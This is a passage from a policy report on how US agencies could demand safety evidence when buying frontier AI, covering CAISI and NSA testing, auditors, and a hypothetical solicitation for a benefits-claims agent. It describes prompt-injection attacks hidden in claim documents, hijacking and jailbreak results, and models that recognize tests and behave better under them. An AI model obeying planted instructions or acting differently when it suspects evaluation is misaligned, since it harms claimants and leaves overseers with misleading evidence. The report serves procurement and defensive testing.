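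In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST did not announce any access to closed models' weights or internal reasoning.

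NIST said the agreements were for sharing information, improving products voluntarily and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities. It did not mention purchasing. A contracting officer who wanted CAISI's findings on a bidder's model would probably have to ask the bidder to supply them or consent to their release.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. AISI, its British counterpart, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The article also notes that the developers' published cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or concentrated on other questions, so this doesn't prove that its work was worse. But a buyer could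 not have learned about any CAISI findings from those cards.

CAISI has also had a turbulent year. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, CyberScoop reported. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the center still had no permanent leader.

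The worst change for buyers was to CAISI's publishing. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the center publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had published security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese AI. CAISI did publish one more assessment in July, a joint study with AISI of a Chinese model. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

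### What one CAISI evaluation could tell a buyer

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on the results. Two of the nine used tasks that are not public. CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check its setup.

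These are four of the nine results, with the overall scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
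| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| **Overall score** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

CAISI calculated the overall score with a method for marking exams. In this method, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, weighting the five areas equally. On the published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek multiplies the odds by about 12. If DeepSeek would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 75 percent.

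A purchasing officer comparing bids would have good reason to ask for scores on tests that the vendor did not choose and could not have seen. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's model was one point behind Opus 4.6 on the public science questions and sixteen points behind on the private programming test.

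The officer could also learn how much each model costs to use. CAISI measured what it cost to solve the same tasks with DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, even though its list price for ordinary input text was more than twice as high. Across the benchmarks, its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

The officer would learn almost nothing about safety. GPT-5.5's score of 71 percent on hacking challenges measures its hacking ability, not whether it would refuse to help a criminal. That ability might make it more useful to an agency's security team and more dangerous in a criminal's hands. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's model itself, while an agency would probably use a hosted version with someone else's filters and instructions added.

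An earlier evaluation came closer to what a safety-minded buyer needs. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including tests of two kinds of attack. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results for DeepSeek's most secure model:

- **Hijacking:** agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
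- **Jailbreaking:** with a common technique for getting around safeguards, it complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.

An official who wanted an agent to read emails from the public could reasonably have ruled out the DeepSeek model on the first result. But the summary groups the American models together, so it would not have helped the official choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, which is the decision a federal agency is more likely to face. Lutnick also used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a foreign bidder, or an American one out of favour, could fairly question the tester's neutrality.

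The July assessment had a similar limit. CAISI and AISI gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, an overall score of 32.2 percent on cyberattack ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, but that the testers did not name them. The assessment was impressively fast, though. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot released the model on 16 July.

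### The NSA's classified tests

The order that led to CAISI's pause also gave the NSA a new version of its old job. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

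A rating under the Orange Book showed buyers that a product had certain protections, whereas a "covered" model is one good enough at hacking to worry the government. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with contracting officers. In August, Rozen (2026) wrote in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House had not yet explained how it would report results.

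Even an official with a clearance would find it awkward to award a contract based on a secret score. Bidders could not prepare for a test they were not allowed to read about, and a losing bidder might not be able to find out why it had lost. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. That would not seem to stop an agency from asking for test results in its own purchases, since a company that refuses can still sell to other customers.

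The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also had both roles in the 1980s, but vendors could at least read the Orange Book and argue about what it meant. The federation proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

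### GSA, the Defense Department and the laboratories

GSA is closest to the purchases. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several developers, and called it an evaluation suite. An agency can use a platform like this to find out which model summarizes its documents best, and perhaps to run its own safety tests on the product its staff would use. But most agencies do not employ people who know how to attack a model, and a trial by ordinary users will rarely reveal what a determined attacker could do.

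Officials can use such trials to research the market before writing a solicitation. If they want to score the results in choosing a winner, they need to test every bidder in the same way, including companies whose models are not on the platform. GSA's contractual right to run benchmarks begins only after award, so the solicitation would have to require a test during the competition.

NIST's new grading platform could become another source of scores. Kelley reported that it uses exclusive data. If developers cannot see the data beforehand, they will find it harder to train for the test. The areas NIST selects will determine whether the grades are relevant to any serious harm.

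The Defense Department has more experience testing what it buys than any civilian agency, but it has no general rating for AI models. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office works on methods for testing AI, but the assessment standard that Congress ordered has not yet been issued. The department may also have too few testing staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its independent office for operational testing, which oversees tests of major weapons, to 46 people, about half its previous size.

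Testing whether a model could help someone with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons requires people who know which answers are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Commerce Department's TRAINS Taskforce included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories at its launch in November 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has also worked directly with Anthropic, assessing Claude models for nuclear risks and helping build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Few other organizations could have done this work, and civilian agencies buying an office assistant should not try to repeat it.

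The laboratories could still support ordinary purchases without revealing secrets by testing a model once and giving agencies a short unclassified finding, for example that a particular version with particular filters stayed below an agreed level of assistance. Agencies would have to trust the laboratories, as buyers in the 1980s trusted evaluators whose vulnerability analysis they could not read.

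### Private evaluators

Private evaluators can be quicker to hire than government testers, and some have had deeper access. METR's reviewers, for example, read internal evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. A bidder could in principle submit a private evaluator's report with its proposal, and the agency could score it, though it would have trouble comparing reports that used different tests.

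The main worry is whether evaluators are independent of the companies whose models they test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given the work of CAISI and AISI, but even those institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

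Some members of Congress want licensed auditors. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Frontier developers would have to hire one, but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would authorize $100 million for CAISI. By mid-2026 Transformer thought the draft had almost no chance of passing in that Congress, mainly because Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

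Even licensed auditors would have an incentive to go easy on the developers that hire them. If a developer can choose among ten licensed firms, each firm knows that a harsh report may lose it the customer. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A government agency could weaken this incentive by choosing the auditor, or by having the auditor report to the government as well as to the developer.

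The other obstacle is a shortage of expertise, which makes the first one worse. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The administration reportedly removed Burns partly because it disliked Anthropic. A rule against hiring anyone from a developer would protect a testing organization's independence but leave it short of qualified staff. A licensing body also needs enough experts of its own to recognize a bad audit. The Pentagon's shortage of cybersecurity assessors suggests that Congress should count the available auditors before making audits compulsory.

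### A standing list or a test for each purchase

With a standing list, one team tests a model and hundreds of agencies use the result. A small agency gets evidence it could not have produced itself, and the developer has to answer only one set of questions. A list also gives whoever runs it a lot of power. A company that cannot get tested may lose sales through no fault of its own, which is why agencies in the 1990s could not simply require listed products. If the White House directs the testers, companies may also suspect that politics affects who gets tested first.

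If each agency tests the models it buys, there is no single gatekeeper, and the evidence fits how the agency will use the model. An agency that gives a model access to benefit records can test it with the same permissions, using fake records and hostile letters from made-up claimants. But if fifty agencies all test whether the same model helps with bioweapons, they will waste a great deal of money, and most will do the testing badly.

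Dividing the work would probably be better. A central body would test each model for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with weapons, hacking ability and vulnerability to common jailbreaks. The buying agency would test the finished system for dangers that depend on its own data and permissions. Agencies used a similar division when the NSA evaluated a product and their own staff certified the installation.

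The central list would be more useful if it gave results instead of a pass or a grade. Each entry could give all the scores, including the bad ones, and state who tested the model, what kind of access they had and the exact configuration they tested. An agency buying a tool for public leaflets might accept a result that would rule the same model out for a laboratory. Publishing results would also let the government list models without first agreeing on one definition of "safe". But officials would have to interpret the scores themselves, and many would want a simple label.

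### Who does the testing, and who pays

Government testers are best suited to work that involves secrets or models without safeguards. They do not need repeat business from developers, and they can share results among agencies. But their budgets and leaders can change quickly, as CAISI's did, and the government, as a customer, may want a new model quickly. Accredited private testers could add capacity and would be less affected by a change of administration. They are best suited to repeatable tests, because an accrediting body can give two firms the same model and check whether they get the same result.

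There are several ways to pay:

- **The government pays for everything.** This keeps testers independent and lets small developers take part. The NSA did this in the 1980s and had to ration its evaluators.
- **The developer pays.** Capacity can grow with demand, but testers then depend on the companies they judge, and small developers may not be able to afford it.
- **Each buying agency pays.** The agency controls the test but may skip it to save money, and later buyers get the benefit for free.
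- **All buyers share the cost.** GSA already collects a fee of 0.75 percent on sales through its Federal Supply Schedule. A similar charge on $200 million of AI orders would raise $1.5 million.

The shared fee looks best for the central tests, because the tester's income wouldn't depend on any one developer's goodwill. It would raise little at first, so Congress or GSA would still have to pay to set up the program. The agency that wants the system should pay for tests of a particular installation.

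### When a new version needs a new test

Testers could not fully examine every update, and version numbers are a poor guide to which updates need a full examination, since vendors choose them. A fixed expiry date for test results, say six months after the test, is easy to administer. It would catch models that change slowly through many small updates, but it could leave a sudden change unexamined for months.

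A central tester could combine the expiry date with automatic checks. It would run a short set of private tests on each new version, which might take days. It would order a full test if the scores moved by more than a set amount, if the developer removed or weakened a safeguard, or if the model gained a new ability such as operating a computer. The tester would also need to change some of the questions regularly so that developers could not train for them, and look for signs that a model had recognized the test.

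CAISI's week-long work on Kimi K3 suggests that a quick check is feasible, at least for one type of risk. The 30 days of early access in Trump's order would let government testers start before a model's release, although developers give that access voluntarily and the benchmarks cover only hacking. If testers used that time well, agencies could have the first results on the day the model went on sale. A careful study of its safeguards would take longer. In the meantime, an agency could keep using the old version for its most sensitive work, if the developer still offered it.

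## What would a solicitation that depends on safety evidence say?

A solicitation that depends on safety evidence would state what the model must not do, set the highest failure rate the agency will accept, and let the agency test every bidder's product before award. It would also list the documents the winner must keep delivering and the consequences if a later version does worse.

The agency, bidders and figures in the following example are imaginary. Each term is marked "1990s" if the trusted-system guides of that decade contained something similar, "current" if a federal clause or memorandum already contains it, and "new" if neither applies.

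### The purchase

A hypothetical federal agency receives 500,000 disability benefit claims a year. It wants an AI agent to read each claim and its supporting letters, check them against the agency's records, write to claimants for missing documents and draft a decision. The agent can also update addresses and bank details. Staff approve every award and refusal. Because the agent's drafts would strongly influence decisions about people's income, this is a high-impact use, and current rules require the agency to test the system before using it.

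The agency's main worry is a claim that contains hidden instructions. For example, someone could add white text to a doctor's letter telling the agent to change another claimant's bank details. The agent could also cause harm without an attacker, perhaps by opening files it does not need while trying to finish a difficult claim.

### The requirement and the tasks

In section C, the agency describes behaviour and leaves the method to bidders. The form comes from the 1990s and the content is new. In paraphrase, it reads:

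> While working on a claim, the agent shall read, change and disclose only the records that the claim requires, even if a document in the claim contains instructions to do otherwise. If it cannot finish within these limits, it shall stop and pass the claim to a staff member. The contractor shall show, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent breaks these limits in fewer than 1 percent of the attacks in the agency's tests.

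A bidder could meet this requirement with a better-trained model, a filter on incoming documents, or software that blocks access to every file except the current claimant's. The agency doesn't name a product, so it avoids the problem officials had in the 1990s when fewer than five listed products met their needs.

The National Computer Security Center warned that the two sides could read such a requirement differently, so the agency defines a failure as any case in which the agent opens, changes or sends out a record it did not need (new). An attempt blocked by another control does not count as a failure, but the contractor must still report it, because a later version might lack that control.

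The agency also ranks failures by severity itself, since a contractor would have a reason to be lenient. The Department of Defense's 2014 wording for defense contracts used four levels, from catastrophic to negligible, and left contractors to work out which functions belonged in the top two. The agency puts changes to the wrong person's bank details in the top level and sets a stricter limit of 0.1 percent for them.

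The statement of work has three tasks:

1. **Attack the installed system** (1990s, with new content). Skilled testers spend at least 20 working days trying to make the agent break its limits, using fake claims and the permissions it will have in service. The contractor corrects what they find and tests again.
2. **Control changes** (1990s and current). The contractor records every change to the model, its standing instructions, its filters and its tools, and reruns the tests before the changed system handles live claims.
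3. **Look for incidents** (new). Each week the contractor searches the agent's activity records for failures, then investigates and reports them.

Howard Johnson, who wrote the Center's model solicitation, advised that the contractor should write the test plan and procedures, even if somebody else ran the tests, because it knew the system best. He also said that penetration tests for B2 and above had to reflect the particular setting and its threats. Few standard jailbreaks involve a forged doctor's letter, so a standard set would not meet that condition here.

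### The data list

The agency plans to decide whether to put the agent into service 120 days after award. Its contract data requirements list has seven items:

| Item | Due | Recipients | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A001 System card for the exact version | At award, then 30 days before each major version and 15 before each minor one | Program office, chief AI officer | Current, but "exact version" is new |
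| A002 Full evaluation reports | 15 days after award, then within 15 days of each later evaluation | Agency testers, independent reviewer | 1990s |
| A003 Safeguard test plan and procedures | 30 days after award | Agency testers, independent reviewer | 1990s |
| A004 Safeguard test report | 75 days after award, then after each retest | Agency testers, independent reviewer, approving official | 1990s, with new content |
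| A005 Incident log | Monthly, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Program office, security office | Current for security incidents, new for the agent's own failures |
| A006 Change record | Monthly, and within seven days of finding that a change weakened a safeguard | Program office, agency testers | 1990s and current |
| A007 Independent review | 105 days after award, then yearly | Approving official, on the same day as the contractor | New |

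The contractor pays for the independent review, but the agency must approve the reviewer. The reviewer sends the review to both on the same day so that the contractor cannot negotiate over the wording before the agency sees it.

Bidders need to know how many documents to price, so the agency tells them to assume four major versions and twelve minor ones a year, and to quote a fixed charge for each extra version. The agency does not require an explanation of how the model works internally, because no developer could supply a useful one.

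### One document in detail

The data item description for A004, the safeguard test report, requires the following:

- **Configuration:** the model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and permissions that the contractor tested, with dates (new).
- **Testers:** who they were, who paid them, how long they worked and what access they had (new).
- **Plan:** the number of trials, the definition of failure and the rule for stopping, all fixed before testing began (1990s, except for the stopping rule).
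- **Counts:** every trial, including refusals and crashes, with a reason for each one that the contractor excluded (1990s).
- **Successful attacks:** a record of each, complete enough for another tester to repeat it, in a restricted annex (new).
- **Test awareness:** any signs that the model suspected a test, with the results for those trials shown separately (new).
- **Corrections:** each fix, the retest, and a check that the fix had not caused a new failure (1990s).
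- **Gaps:** kinds of attack that nobody tried, and actions that the system does not log, with reasons (1990s for logging, otherwise new).

The agency needs the full counts because a percentage can change greatly with its denominator, as it did in the British sandbox experiment on Mythos 5.2. It can then calculate the failure rate with and without refusals and decide which figure better reflects its risk.

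The contractor can use its own format, but the main text may not exceed 15 pages, and the raw results must be in a file the agency's software can read. If any of the eight parts is missing, the agency rejects the report and counts the item as late.

### What bidders submit and how they win

In section L, the agency asks each bidder for five things:

- a list of the tests, reviews and cards that already exist for its product, with a reason for any it will not supply (1990s)
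- the name of the person responsible for safety testing (1990s)
- a separate price for each document and retest (1990s)
- two weeks' access to the configured system, so that the agency can run its own tests on fake claims (new)
- a letter from the developer, if the bidder did not build the model, listing the documents the developer will supply (new)

The two weeks of access do the most to make the award depend on evidence, because GSA's clause lets an agency run its benchmarks only after the award. Zava advises buyers to test the service they will use, but that service does not exist during bidding. Each bidder therefore has to freeze its configuration for the test, and the agency repeats the test on the winner's installed system.

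Under Section M, the agency rejects any bid whose system fails more than twice in 628 trials or that lacks a test report for the configuration offered (new). Bidders that meet this minimum can earn up to 40 points for safety evidence and 60 for handling ordinary claims well (1990s). The agency then weighs the points against price.

The agency accepts a review from any qualified evaluator with no stake in the bidder, not only a test by CAISI. This follows Barbara Guttman's rule that a bidder must be able to earn full marks by methods open to everyone.

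### How many tests are enough

Suppose the agent fails each attack with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is as high as the agency's limit, the agency wants a clean result to have at most a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials. The inequality reverses because the logarithm of 1 − p is negative:

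n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the agency needs 299 trials with no failures. For 0.1 percent, it is 2,994.2, so the agency needs 2,995. The number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by the limit.

A system with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would complete 299 trials without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that a system that completes them without a failure has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate under 1 percent.

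Requiring a perfect score is hard on good products. A system that fails only once in a thousand attacks, ten times better than the requirement, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The agency can reduce this risk by running more trials and allowing a failure or two:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate under 1% | Chance of rejecting a system whose true rate is 0.1% |
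|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

This is why the floor in the illustration is two failures in 628 trials. For bank details, the agency runs 2,995 trials on the winner's installed system and allows no failures. A simple program can check whether an account number changed, so checking the results takes little staff time. Having staff read each record for five minutes would take about 250 hours.

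Trials are independent only if the attacks differ. If one attack fails, 299 rewordings of it will probably fail too, and the agency will have learned little about other attacks. An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose one attack works every time but makes up only one in 500 test cases. The agent could easily pass, but a criminal who discovered that attack could use it on every claim. The 20 days of work by skilled attackers are meant to find such weaknesses.

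The calculation fails if the model behaves differently under test, because p is then the failure rate in tests, not in service. A model that recognized every trial as a test and behaved perfectly would pass all 299, or any larger number, however it handled real claims. The evidence is also weaker if the model suspects a test in only some trials. In one British evaluation, Mythos 5.2 raised that possibility 96 percent of the time. If a model behaved perfectly in 96 percent of the agency's 299 trials because it suspected a test, only about 12 trials would be informative, and 12 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent.

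That is a worst case, since a model that identifies a task as a likely test does not always change its behaviour. The agency can make its tests harder to recognize by building them from old claims, with the original layouts and spelling mistakes, and by mixing them into ordinary work after awarding the contract. But the agency cannot be sure this has worked, so it should not give the agent every permission based on a test score.

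### Two bids

Alder, an integrator, offers another company's model for $18.0 million over three years. Birch, a developer, offers its own for $19.6 million. They handle ordinary claims equally well. Alder failed twice in the 628 trials and Birch did not fail at all, so both are above the floor. The evaluators score their safety evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Maximum | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
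| Attacks by skilled testers on the configuration offered | 15 | 8 | 13 |
| Independent review | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Incident and change history | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Plan for retesting | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **40** | **21** | **32** |

The evaluators give no points for the difference between two failures and none, because if two equally safe systems had two failures between them, both would occur in the same system about half the time.

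Birch's outside reviewer found four ways to mislead the agent. Birch fixed three and disclosed that the fourth, which involves claims with dozens of letters, still sometimes works. The agency can send those claims to staff. Alder reports no open weaknesses, but nobody outside the company has looked for any, so Birch scores higher.

Birch loses points on its history because it took five weeks to notice one incident. The evaluators score how quickly and completely a bidder found and reported its incidents rather than how few it had, because rewarding low counts would give the best score to a company that never looked for them.

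Birch costs $1.6 million more than Alder, about 9 percent. To choose Birch, the agency has to explain what the extra evidence is worth, not just cite an 11-point lead. The evaluators expect the independent review of Alder's system to take three months longer than the review of Birch's, since the reviewer would be starting from nothing. Each month of delay would cost the agency $600,000 in overtime for claims staff. The total of $1.8 million justifies Birch's higher price. If Alder had bid $15 million, the gap would be $4.6 million and Alder should probably win.

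### Acceptance, new versions and remedies

After award, these terms apply:

| Event | Term | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The agency repeats its tests on the installed system. The agent then drafts decisions alongside staff for 30 days without power to act, and an official decides which permissions to grant. | 1990s, except for the trial run |
| Payment | The agency holds back 20 percent of the first year's price until acceptance. | New |
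| New version | The agency gets 30 days with a major version, or 15 with a minor one, while the old version is still running. The new version handles no live claims until it passes. | Current, but the ban on live use is new |
| Weakened safeguard | The contractor gives notice within seven days, and the agency can order a retest. | Current, but the retest is new |
| Suspension | The agency can stop using the agent at any time. Its payments stop too if the cause is a failed test, a late test report or a serious incident. | Current, but the stop in payments is new |
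| Failure to correct | After written notice and 30 days to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and recover removal costs, up to 25 percent of the order. | Current for bias, new for safety |

GSA's June draft also required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, as Crowell & Moring noted. This is fair to the contractor, and the agency can wait because it can suspend the agent immediately.

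The 30 days with a new version are useful only if the agency is ready to test. Zava recommends agreeing on when the period starts and which connection the buyer will use, then running the old and new versions through the same cases. Agencies should also keep their own test cases and tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer that relied on OpenAI's service to test a replacement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have had to rebuild its tests while preparing to switch models.

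If a new version fails and the developer retires the old one anyway, staff must process the claims by hand. At 500,000 claims a year, that is about 2,000 each working day. The agency therefore needs enough trained staff to do this for several weeks, or it will struggle to use its right to suspend the agent.

### Published proposals

State AI contracts rarely include such requirements. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, analyses thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77 percent of the provisions. Only 5.3 percent concerned transparency, 3.0 percent cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability.

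Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari propose that states adopt standard clauses based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk. They also want states to review riskier purchases more strictly, as San José and Colorado do, and to require vendors to supply fact sheets to win or renew a contract. The fact sheet resembles the system card in the illustration. Making renewal depend on it is a good addition because it gives the vendor a reason to keep the fact sheet accurate after the sale.

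States often share contracts, with one state negotiating terms that others adopt, so a well-written safety clause could spread quickly. The Federation of American Scientists warns that shared contracts also concentrate risk, since a weak clause would spread just as fast.

Zava's advice for private buyers is more practical. He recommends that the vendor demonstrate each right before the customer relies on it, by providing a successor model the customer can call, a benchmark run on the production system, a sample deletion record and an activity record the customer can retrieve. The benefits agency could add these to its acceptance test at little cost. For instance, if the sample activity record omitted the agent's changes to bank details, the agency would find out before an investigator needed a record of them.

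None of these proposals would have a buyer reject a model because too many attacks on it succeed. A vendor could therefore supply every document on time and keep its contract despite poor results.

### Cost and small vendors

Contractors objected to GSA's far lighter terms. TechNet (2026), a technology industry group, argued that the March draft would impose "a distinct federal operating model" on companies that had expected to sell on commercial terms. In its market analysis *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, GovWin IQ expected the draft to create barriers and compliance costs for prime contractors of every size. Small companies are already scarce in some of GSA's AI buying. Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates governmentwide deals directly with technology companies, and the program's first direct contract with a small business came only in October 2026 (Konkel,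 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

The illustration would make this worse if agencies used it for every purchase. An independent review costing $500,000 would add less than 3 percent to an $18 million contract but 50 percent to a $1 million contract, which is about the median value of the state AI contracts in one dataset that Kim and Kesari examined. An agency buying a tool to summarize public documents should probably ask for only a system card and a change record.

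For riskier purchases, the agency can cover some of the cost. In the illustration, it pays for the tests during the competition, so a losing bidder spends little beyond setting up its system. Several agencies could also share one review of the same model. PSC asked GSA to phase in its clause, and an agency could do the same by accepting an older review for the first year. But a small company that wants to run an agent with access to half a million people's bank details should not be exempt from testing.

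### Resellers that cannot compel the developer

Alder can test its own installation, but the developer has the evaluation reports and decides when the model changes. Birch does not have this problem. BSA, a software industry association, told GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. Hayes, Shirley and Timm explained that under the March draft, a contractor would have had to find a way to make the developer comply or stop using its model.

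In 2014, the Department of Defense took the opposite approach and told contractors to put its main security duties into subcontracts with every supplier of critical parts, at all tiers. That can work with a company that makes parts for weapons, but a frontier developer with millions of other customers may refuse those terms.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA for a safe harbor to protect contractors from liability if they broke the clause because a developer refused to cooperate. It also wanted contractors to have to make only commercially reasonable efforts to get information from developers. It is reasonable not to punish Alder for another company's refusal, but with a safe harbor alone, the agency could run a system without safety evidence and nobody would be responsible for supplying it.

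The illustration separates liability from eligibility. Alder is liable for what it controls: the installation, the attack tests, the activity records and its own changes. For everything else, it submits the developer's letter, and the developer can send confidential reports straight to the agency. Alder can still bid without a letter, but it scores low on evidence. If the developer later stops cooperating, Alder pays no penalty, but the agency can suspend the agent, stop paying and end the contract.

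In the 1990s, Johnson similarly encouraged bidders to buy existing evidence from a product's developer. However, a developer could help a favoured reseller and ignore the others. To prevent this, the agency could credit a developer's documents only if the developer offers them on the same terms to every company bidding with its model. Alder also needs the developer's permission to attack the model if the usage policy would otherwise forbid it.

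### Scoring good writing

Skilled proposal writers could make a company's weak safety work sound impressive, as they could under the Defense Department's 2014 criteria. AI makes this worse because any bidder can now use it to produce hundreds of fluent pages overnight.

In the illustration, only the retesting plan, worth 5 of the 40 points, depends mainly on a bidder's promises. The other 35 points depend on test records, logs and an outsider's findings, and the agency uses its own test to decide who stays in the competition. Evaluators can also choose ten trials from a bidder's report and repeat them, and the bidder must explain any results that do not match.

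This does not remove the advantage entirely, because a good writer can make a narrow test look broad. The agency needs at least one evaluator who has attacked such systems and will notice which attacks the test left out.

### Protests

A losing bidder could argue that the hidden test was unfair or had little to do with the agency's needs. The agency should therefore publish the definition of failure, the number of trials, the kinds of attack and some sample cases, and keep only the actual test cases secret. It should test every bidder under the same conditions and show each one the records of its own failures. The agency can easily explain how the tests relate to its needs, since they use the same kinds of claims that the agent would process. A benefits office would find it much harder to defend a general test of knowledge about weapons.

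The 1 percent limit is also open to challenge, because the agency could have chosen 2 percent or half a percent, so it should write down its reasoning before bids arrive. For example, if one claim in 1,000 contained an attack, the agency would face 500 attacks a year, and about five would succeed at a 1 percent failure rate. Staff could probably find and correct five, but the 50 that would succeed at a 10 percent rate might overwhelm them.

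An agency that adds safety terms to an existing contract may face less risk of a protest. A summary on longform.social describes a case in which the Government Accountability Office dismissed a protest over a modification to a Federal Supply Schedule contract, because the office treats such changes as contract administration. The protester was also only a potential subcontractor to the reseller Carahsoft and had not bid for the contract. A developer that sells only through resellers might likewise be unable to protest. The same limits could protect an agency that dropped its safety terms after award, so protests by rivals are not a reliable way to enforce those terms.

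## Does the government have the bargaining power, and would it use it for safety?

The federal government has some bargaining power over frontier AI developers, but little of it comes from what it pays them, because its direct contracts are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. More comes from classified work, from the many other companies that sell to the government, and from competition among developers. In the best-documented case so far, in early 2026, the Pentagon used this power to try to make Anthropic give up limits on how the military could use its models.

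### How much the contracts are worth

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each for up to $200 million. The department may spend far less than that. When it announced OpenAI's agreement that June, it committed only about $2 million.

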